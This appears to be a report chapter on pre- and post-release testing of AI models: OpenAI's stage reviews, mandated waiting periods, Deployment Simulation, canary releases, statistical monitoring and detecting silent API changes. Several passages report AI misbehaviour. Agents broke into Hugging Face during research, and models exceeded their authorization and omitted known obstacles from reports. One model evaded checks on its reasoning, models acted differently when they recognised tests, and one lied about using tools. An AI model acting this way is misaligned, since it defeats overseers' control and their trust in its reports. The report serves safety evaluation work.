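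### OpenAI's reviews between stages

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model only before release is not enough, because an unreleased model can also do harm. People inside the company could misuse the model, it could act against its developer's intentions, and thieves could steal its weights. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities earlier and forecasting them before training begins.

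OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. Limited internal use revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access. It built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment over long tasks and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access.

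On 28 September, OpenAI extended the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous.

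OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. It also calls for stronger evidence of alignment during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives details of the first two stages:

- *Research.* Models train in isolated environments without live internet access. OpenAI rebuilt its internal research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 20 September a model in training still got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It can now stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds.
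- *Internal deployment.* Employees can give the model access to more of the internet, their Slack messages, the company's code and its internal systems. Isolation protects less at this stage, so OpenAI relies more on alignment tests, safeguards in the surrounding system and real-time monitoring.

At the external stage, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by large numbers of customers. A regression in alignment becomes more serious as soon as employees start using the model, because a model that exceeds its instructions can then reach the code and systems used to build its successors. To supplement the review, OpenAI counts *misalignment flags*, or signs of bad behaviour, at successive steps of reinforcement learning, which helps it notice regressions early and decide whether to continue or change the run. OpenAI accepts that the new process will slow its releases.

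### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of internal tests, saying that it fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

The GPT-6.2 results make OpenAI's standard harder to interpret. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading checks on its written reasoning. OpenAI therefore released a model that had regressed in one of the two areas it cited for holding back GPT-6.1. The new model may have regressed less in that area than GPT-6.1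 did, or OpenAI may have given more weight to the other area, staying within scope, where a failure can do immediate damage. If OpenAI published a limit for each measure, outsiders could tell which explanation is right.

### A waiting period before internal use

A stage review doesn't guarantee that testers have enough time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 November, proposed a legal minimum for testing time. A company could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after it filed the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so the auditor could check that the version in use was the version tested. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

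The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt as harmless, and in an emergency the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint to deal with a specific incident. annawang would increase the wait over time mainly because some problems are hard to find quickly, such as those that appear in long tasks, in swarms of agents or in models with memory. The developer could keep training during the wait, because annawang fears that a ban on training the next checkpoint would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

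Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a similar rule, but his aim is to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among its five principles for legislation and proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

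Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, argue that the rule would do little to slow AI progress, because research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker. Using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These figures depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model. Even if the estimates are right, a 60-day wait would still give testers 60 more days to evaluate the new model.

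elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare waiting periods with a limit on the share of computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. They consider the limit about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because the limit slows research at once while the wait has longer-term benefits.

Enforcement is also difficult. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic's voluntary 14-day period because the company alone decides whether work counts as exempt safety research or as making models more capable. An auditor would help, but a hash only establishes which weights the company filed and when. To confirm that nobody used them for other work, the auditor would also need records of every run.

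Delaying only the public release could make matters worse, because the company would still be using the untested model internally. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes such delays unless development and internal use are delayed too. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would restrict companies to publicly released models for their own research, so that outsiders could see how capable those models were. He concedes that this would not slow progress enough by itself. The restriction would also give companies a reason to release a model sooner if they wanted to use it for research, which could weaken the release gate.

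For testing, the length of the wait matters most. A 14-day wait includes 10 business days, half of what the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, while a 60-day wait includes about 43. With only 14 days, evaluators would have to do much of their work on earlier checkpoints and then show that the results still held for the final one.

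## Testing a candidate on real past conversations

A candidate can do worse than its baseline on a safety test and still misbehave less often in use. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of bad answers on its test of requests for help with violence rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In real ChatGPT conversations, such answers fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The paper studies a different kind of test, in which the candidate responds to real conversations that people had with an earlier model.

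### Why a fixed suite does not predict failure rates

OpenAI's test consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so GPT-5.1 failed on it about 200 times as often as in actual use. Such prompts are an efficient way to find failures, but they are rare in ordinary conversations. The test also covers only known problems, and a new version may fail in a way nobody has written a test for, as GPT-4o did when it began to flatter its users.

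Models can also recognise that many test conversations are not real use, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each one came from a test. It labelled 99% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It recognised most of the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

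A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes the model's answers. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests. On average the models complied with 18.0% of them, but with only 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response. A developer testing with the second prompt would have overestimated how safe the models would be for users. But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt presented the situation as real, so the models may become more careful whenever a prompt emphasises consequences.

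What happens when a model suspects a test by itself is harder to establish. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Holding 5,000 of its neurons at a constant level nearly stopped it from mentioning tests, and it also refused fewer harmful requests. But the missing mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, so the intervention had partly damaged the model's safety behaviour itself.

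Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also miss the problem. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add more type hints (labels for kinds of data) in tests than in ordinary work. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a 7-point gap between tests and ordinary work remained. Frequent mentions are a problem too. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

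### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI published its method, *Deployment Simulation*, in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removes information that could identify the users.
2. It keeps each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and deletes the old model's answer and everything after it.
3. The candidate writes a new answer to that message.
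4. An automated audit searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A judge model then checks each answer against a fixed description of every known kind.
5. The share of answers that show a given misbehaviour becomes the forecast of its rate after release. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same judge on real conversations and compares the results.

Suppose a user has discussed a loan over several messages and now asks for the total interest. The candidate types the calculation into its web browser tool and presents the result as something it found by searching. The judge would count this as *calculator hacking*, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour in the period they studied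 and was fairly common.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

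OpenAI's existing test of challenging prompts covers nine kinds of prohibited content. Over three updates, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). The challenging prompts missed six cases, three of them about extremism, where the test recorded 0% bad answers for every model and so could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7, a much less decisive difference.

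The forecasts were usually about the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
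|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation gave clear warning that GPT-5.4 would make false claims about its tools three times as often. But it also predicted large drops in fabricated facts and calculator hacking, both of which became more common. The calculator hacking forecast was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

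The forecasts were also no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI reasonably emphasises the second figure because large changes matter most for a release, but a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release. However, a developer who assumes no change will never be warned of a regression, so a forecast can be more useful without being more accurate on average.

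To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again, a null test of the simulation because the model was unchanged. For some categories, the rates were far from those in real use. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. If the simulation had reproduced the real service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

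GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. This realism probably does not explain the simulation's lead over the challenging prompts, because those also come from real conversations. A more likely reason is that the simulation samples conversations at random instead of choosing the ones that went wrong.

### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

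A random sample contains few rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 answers, the chance that a replay of 10,000 conversations contains none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 = 37%

It takes about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. Measuring a change takes far more. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂, the number of conversations needed for each version is roughly

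n = 7.84 (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a doubling in a behaviour's rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 therefore takes about 235,000 conversations per version. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and still relies on adversarial testing for rare but severe failures.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose 80% of failures occur in the 1% of conversations that mention medicines. Replaying 5,000 of these would reveal about 40 failures, while replaying 5,000 random conversations would probably reveal one or none. The developer then multiplies 40 in 5,000 by 1%, which gives a rate of 0.8 per 10,000 conversations overall. The developer would probably miss the other 20% of failures, which are scattered among the remaining conversations, so the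 method works only as well as the developer can guess where failures occur. OpenAI has a tool called LASER that makes such guesses by combining simple classifiers with reasoning models.

The judge's mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. Suppose 100,000 answers contain 10 real failures and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good answers. It will flag about 110 answers in total. If the next version fails twice as often, the judge will flag about 120, so a doubling will look like a 9% rise. People or a stronger judge can recheck the flagged answers, but nobody can recheck all the others for missed failures.

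Williams and colleagues reply that they used judges OpenAI had validated for its safety reports. They accept that the judges may be imperfect, and that some rely on the candidate's written reasoning, which may be harder to follow in future models. The check after release cannot reveal the judge's mistakes because it uses the same judge. If the judge misses half of all fabricated facts both times, the forecast can still match the rate measured after release, even though both are half the true rate.

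### Coding agents

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased candidate acting on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate each tool's response.

Williams and colleagues applied this method to about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected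 from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in simulation, it misbehaved at rates roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories. A model more capable than GPT-5.4 might still notice differences between real and simulated tools, so developers need to repeat the realism test with each new candidate.

### What past conversations leave out

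A replay stops after one answer, so it misses how the person would react and where the conversation could go next. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. This is plausible for a single disallowed answer, but less so for problems that build up gradually. For example, the simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 32.1, though other flaws in the simulation could also explain the gap.

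Old conversations also lack the new uses that a better model attracts. In the GPT-5.4 study, changes in what people asked contributed less to the largest errors than the imperfect simulation did. The researchers recommend using the most recent conversations available, and they warn that their results do not cover a sudden expansion in what a model can do. Any collection of past conversations will also miss some dangerous situations. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models.

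Privacy limits the sample further. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models, and left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's use, and people with sensitive problems may be more likely to choose settings that exclude their conversations.

Outsiders cannot obtain these conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. In the main study, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons,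 compared with 50% for guessing. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, errors with WildChat were about 37 times as large as in the others. An outside auditor can therefore use public data for a rough check of ordinary chat, but needs newer data to check agents.

### Shadow traffic

A developer can also test a candidate on live requests, which reflect current use. With *shadow traffic*, the service sends a copy of a user's request to the candidate while the current model answers the user. The developer saves the candidate's answer for grading and never shows it to the user. Because the candidate runs on the real servers, the developer can find slow responses and serving faults, and avoids the mismatch between simulation and service that caused OpenAI's largest errors.

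Shadow traffic does not show how users react to the candidate, because they reply to the current model's answer. The candidate also needs simulated or read-only tools. If a customer asks for a refund and the current model issues it, a shadow candidate with the same access would issue a second one.

The developer also pays to generate a second answer to each copied request. A service that receives 50 million requests a day and copies 1% of them pays for 500,000 extra answers daily. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear about 50 times among them. A developer can save money by replaying past conversations for most candidates and using shadow traffic only for the one or two closest to release. The developer still needs an A/B test to learn how people respond to the new answers.

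## Detecting regressions after release

Developers use replays and shadow traffic to test a candidate before anyone depends on it. Some faults still appear only after release, because the tests missed them or because the developer later changed the prompt, the settings or the serving software. Developers therefore compare versions again during release and keep testing the live system afterwards.

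### Canary releases and rollback

In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version for a limited time while the others keep the old one. The developer then extends the change to everyone, rolls it back or alerts a person (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018, *Canary Analysis Service*). According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, changes to configuration or to an outside component can also make a system fail, so developers have reason to use canaries for those changes as well as for new weights.

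The size of the canary determines how long the comparison takes. Suppose a fault raises the rate of bad answers from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000. By the formula for rare failures, the developer needs about 78,000 requests in each group. If the service receives a million requests a day, a 1% canary takes about eight days to collect that many and a 10% canary takes less than one. Either way, users receive about 39 extra bad answers before the developer has enough data. But if the new version failed on every request, the larger canary would affect ten times as many people in its first hour. Developers therefore often start small and widen the release in stages, waiting a minimum time, called a *soak period*, at each stage.

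The comparison needs a control group that uses the old version during the same hours, because people ask different things at night and at weekends. It also has to cover more than averages, which can stay the same while the worst cases get worse. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, give an example from Netflix, where engineers track the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. The longest delays can grow without changing the average, which hurts people with slow connections most. A chatbot's waiting times can change in the same way.

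Rolling back is quick only if the old version is still ready to run. A rollback may also reach some customers later than others, as Anthropic found in 2025 when it repaired a fault on its own service and on two cloud platforms.

### Looking at the results more than once

Engineers want to stop a bad canary as soon as possible, so they check the results repeatedly. Netflix's earlier canary system used statistical tests that are valid only if run once, but Lindon and colleagues found that developers ran them several times during an experiment, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

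An *anytime-valid* test limits the total chance of a false alarm, however often the developer checks the results. If the canary and control groups are the same size, the developer can adapt the sequential test that stops a suite early, counting each canary failure as a loss and each control failure as a gain. The same multipliers, 1.2 for a canary failure and 0.8 for a control failure, suit a canary that fails 50% more often than the control. If the canary is as good as the control, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. After 29 canary failures and 10 control failures, the evidence is 21, and the developer can roll back.

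This protection makes the test less sensitive. If the developer had checked the results only once, after 39 failures, an alarm would have required only about 27 of them to come from the canary. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops tests of this kind for counts of errors and successes. Lindon and colleagues apply the same principle to whole distributions, such as all the waiting times in each group. They also add a rule that ends the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter, since otherwise the test of a good version might never end.

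### Why a daily test needs a different threshold

Once everyone has the new version, the developer no longer has a control group, but can run a fixed test suite on the live system every day, through the same servers that users reach. If the developer applies an ordinary 5% significance test to each day's score, an unchanged model will produce about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

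A *control chart* sets a stricter limit, based on how much the score varied while the model was working normally. Suppose the daily score averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer raises an alarm only when a score falls below 77%, which is 3 standard deviations below the average, an unchanged model causes a false alarm about once in two years. But the chart compares each day's score with the limit separately, so a lasting drop of 1 point takes 44 days on average to trigger an alarm.

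Adding up the evidence from successive days is much faster. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, uses the formula

S = max(0, yesterday's S + expected score − today's score − k)

where k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the smallest drop worth detecting. The developer raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. In this example the expected score is 80, k is 0.5 and h is 5.

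| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| S | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

No score falls below 77%, but S passes 5 on day 9. The chart also helps the developer estimate when a change began, which is called *change-point detection*. S was last zero on day 3, so the drop probably started on day 4, and the developer can check what engineers deployed that day.

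The limit h depends on how many false alarms the staff can investigate and how long they can let a real drop last. The table gives approximate averages for the example. The last column is for a developer who watches 50 independent suites.

| Limit h | Days to detect a 1-point drop | Days between false alarms, one suite | Days between false alarms, 50 suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 338 | 7 |
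| 5 | 10 | 938 | 19 |
| 8 | 16 | 19,100 | 382 |

With 50 suites, a limit of 8 is sensible because it cuts false alarms from one every 19 days to about one a year and delays detection by only six days. A developer can accept a lower limit if responding to an alarm takes little work, such as rerunning the suite. These figures assume that one day's noise is unrelated to the next day's. Server load or a new judge model can affect scores for several days in a row, so the developer should also try the limit on past scores and count the alarms.

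### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users received worse answers from Claude in August and September 2025. The weights had not changed. Three separate faults in the serving software overlapped:

- **Routing.** Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent many more requests there.
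- **Corrupted text.** A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting or a program an obvious syntax error.
- **Token selection.** The software that finds the most probable next tokens used a fast approximation, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, and Anthropic exposed it by removing the workaround.

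| Fault | Models affected | Dates (2025) | Share of requests on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Corrupted text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | Not published |
| Corrupted text | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August (the report gives both); rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

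The routing fault was far less common on the cloud platforms, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. On Anthropic's own service, about 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one request sent to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server. A few people therefore had a bad experience for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing, which made their reports seem contradictory.

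An average score would have missed the routing fault at first because the fault affected so little traffic. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so suppose that they succeeded 40% of the time instead of 80%. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the average falls by 0.008 × 40, or 0.32 points. If 10% of items change outcome between runs, the sample-size formula gives about 77,000 items for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and only about 600 of them would reach a wrong server. With 16% of traffic misrouted, the average falls by 6.4 points and about 190 items are enough. The CUSUM chart in the example, with a limit of 5, would usually detect the larger drop on the first day but would take about three months on average to detect the smaller one.

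If the misrouted answers succeeded 70% of the time, the first drop would be only 0.08 points, and the test would need about 1.2 million items to detect it. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the effect on test scores may have been this small.

Testing each group of servers separately would have needed far less data. With success rates of 80% and 40%, about 20 items on each kind of server would probably have revealed the difference. Corrupted text also needs its own check, which can be a program that looks for Thai characters in answers to English questions without judging the quality of the answers.

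Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small canary groups first, but says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the token-selection bug could affect one request but not the next, even with the same prompt. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

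Afterwards, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests to distinguish working servers from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. It replaced the approximation with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems and to build better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

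### Claude Code in spring 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code again complained of worse answers, although the model and its servers were working normally. Anthropic traced the complaints to a lower default reasoning effort set in March, word limits added to the system prompt in April, and a bug that discarded Claude's record of its own reasoning.

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its choices, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and used tools oddly. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances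 faster, because the service could no longer reuse text it had recently processed.

The change passed human and automated reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Tests that start every attempt in a clean environment, which is good practice for other reasons, will miss such a bug unless one of them simulates a long pause. Tests that call the model directly would also have missed it, because the API was unaffected.

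Most users kept the lower default for reasoning effort even after Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the setting easier to change, which shows how much a default matters. Only a broader suite had revealed the 3% drop from the word limits, and the drop appeared on just one of its evaluations. A single drop of that size among many tests could be noise. But it appeared in both models, and removing a line from a prompt takes little effort, so Anthropic was right to act without waiting for stronger evidence.

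Anthropic now plans soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, and wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. It also had two of its models review the faulty code. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

### Detecting silent changes from outside

Customers cannot see a provider's deployment log, so they have to infer changes from the answers they receive. Early attempts compared benchmark scores, as Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did in 2023 for versions of ChatGPT, using several benchmarks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) object that this method takes thousands of queries, and that the study compared openly different versions, so it did not test whether a supposedly fixed model had changed. They also describe DailyBench,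 a project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) criticise multiple-choice and short-answer tests for covering few of the things people use models for. At a low temperature, these tests also show only whether the model's most likely answer has changed, not how often it gives other answers.

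Gao and colleagues instead test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The reference answers come from published weights, or from the same API at an earlier date. The test has three steps:

1. For each prompt, collect about ten answers from the reference and ten from the API.
2. Count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose pairs from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and pairs from different sources at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.
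3. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times. If shuffling rarely produces a distance as large as 6, the two sources probably differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting altered models, such as those with compressed weights. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test.

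A customer who wants to check every hour needs a cheaper test. Some services report the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and check whether the average log probabilities have shifted. The table shows how well three methods distinguished five small open models from 290 altered copies. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

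| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

They then monitored 189 services from 10 providers for over four months. With hourly checks on so many services, a limit of 3 standard deviations would have produced about 500 false alarms even if the noise had been normally distributed, so they set the limit at 12 and required a minimum size of change. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI services. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers would not give details and two did not reply, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

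Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses very short prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so the reply varies even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same reply. An unchanged model with an even tie can also give three identical replies by chance. This happens a quarter of the time on one prompt, but on five prompts at once only about once in 1,000 checks.

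At least one prompt of this kind existed for 78% of the 131 services tested. Daily checks on 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, in which the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

Resellers can substitute a cheaper model and keep charging for the expensive one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by asking a service to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, 50 times for each of five prompts. Models differ in how often they make each choice, so the pattern of choices identifies them. The test distinguished nearly all pairs among 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An audit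 cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to record the genuine model's choices.

All these tests can show that answers differ from the reference, but not why. Miao and colleagues found that changing a setting could trigger an alarm even when the model stayed the same. A difference also may not be a decline in quality. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming problems, their measure of distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

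Passing is even weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao's test to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested and does not certify that the service is genuine. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that resemble ordinary requests, but it needs full access to a copy of the genuine model, so it cannot be used for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

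The best reference for a business that depends on a closed model is its own record of the model's earlier answers, so it has to start collecting them before anything goes wrong. It can run a cheap change detector every hour and run its own regression suite whenever the detector raises an alarm. If the suite finds no regression, the business may have no reason to complain, because even Anthropic's promise to keep a model's weights fixed allows changes to the software around them.

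## How repeated use makes a test suite misleading

The more often a developer uses a regression suite to choose between versions, the less reliable the suite's scores become. Each choice favours the version that happened to suit those particular questions, so the model gradually becomes fitted to the suite and scores higher than its real quality warrants. Researchers call this *adaptive overfitting*. It can happen without contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in the training data.

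### The best of twenty equal candidates

Suppose 20 candidates would all answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and the developer tests each one with a standard error of one point. The scores differ only by chance, but the highest of the 20 will be 1.9 points too high on average. If the developer releases that candidate, its reported score will be about 82%, but its expected score on a fresh set of questions is still 80%, so the model will seem to have got worse although nobody has changed it.

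| Equally good candidates | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score (standard errors) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The bias in the top-scoring candidate's result grows slowly with the number of candidates, k, and averages at most √(2 ln k) standard errors. Rerunning that candidate on the same questions removes only part of the bias, because some of it comes from which questions happened to be chosen.

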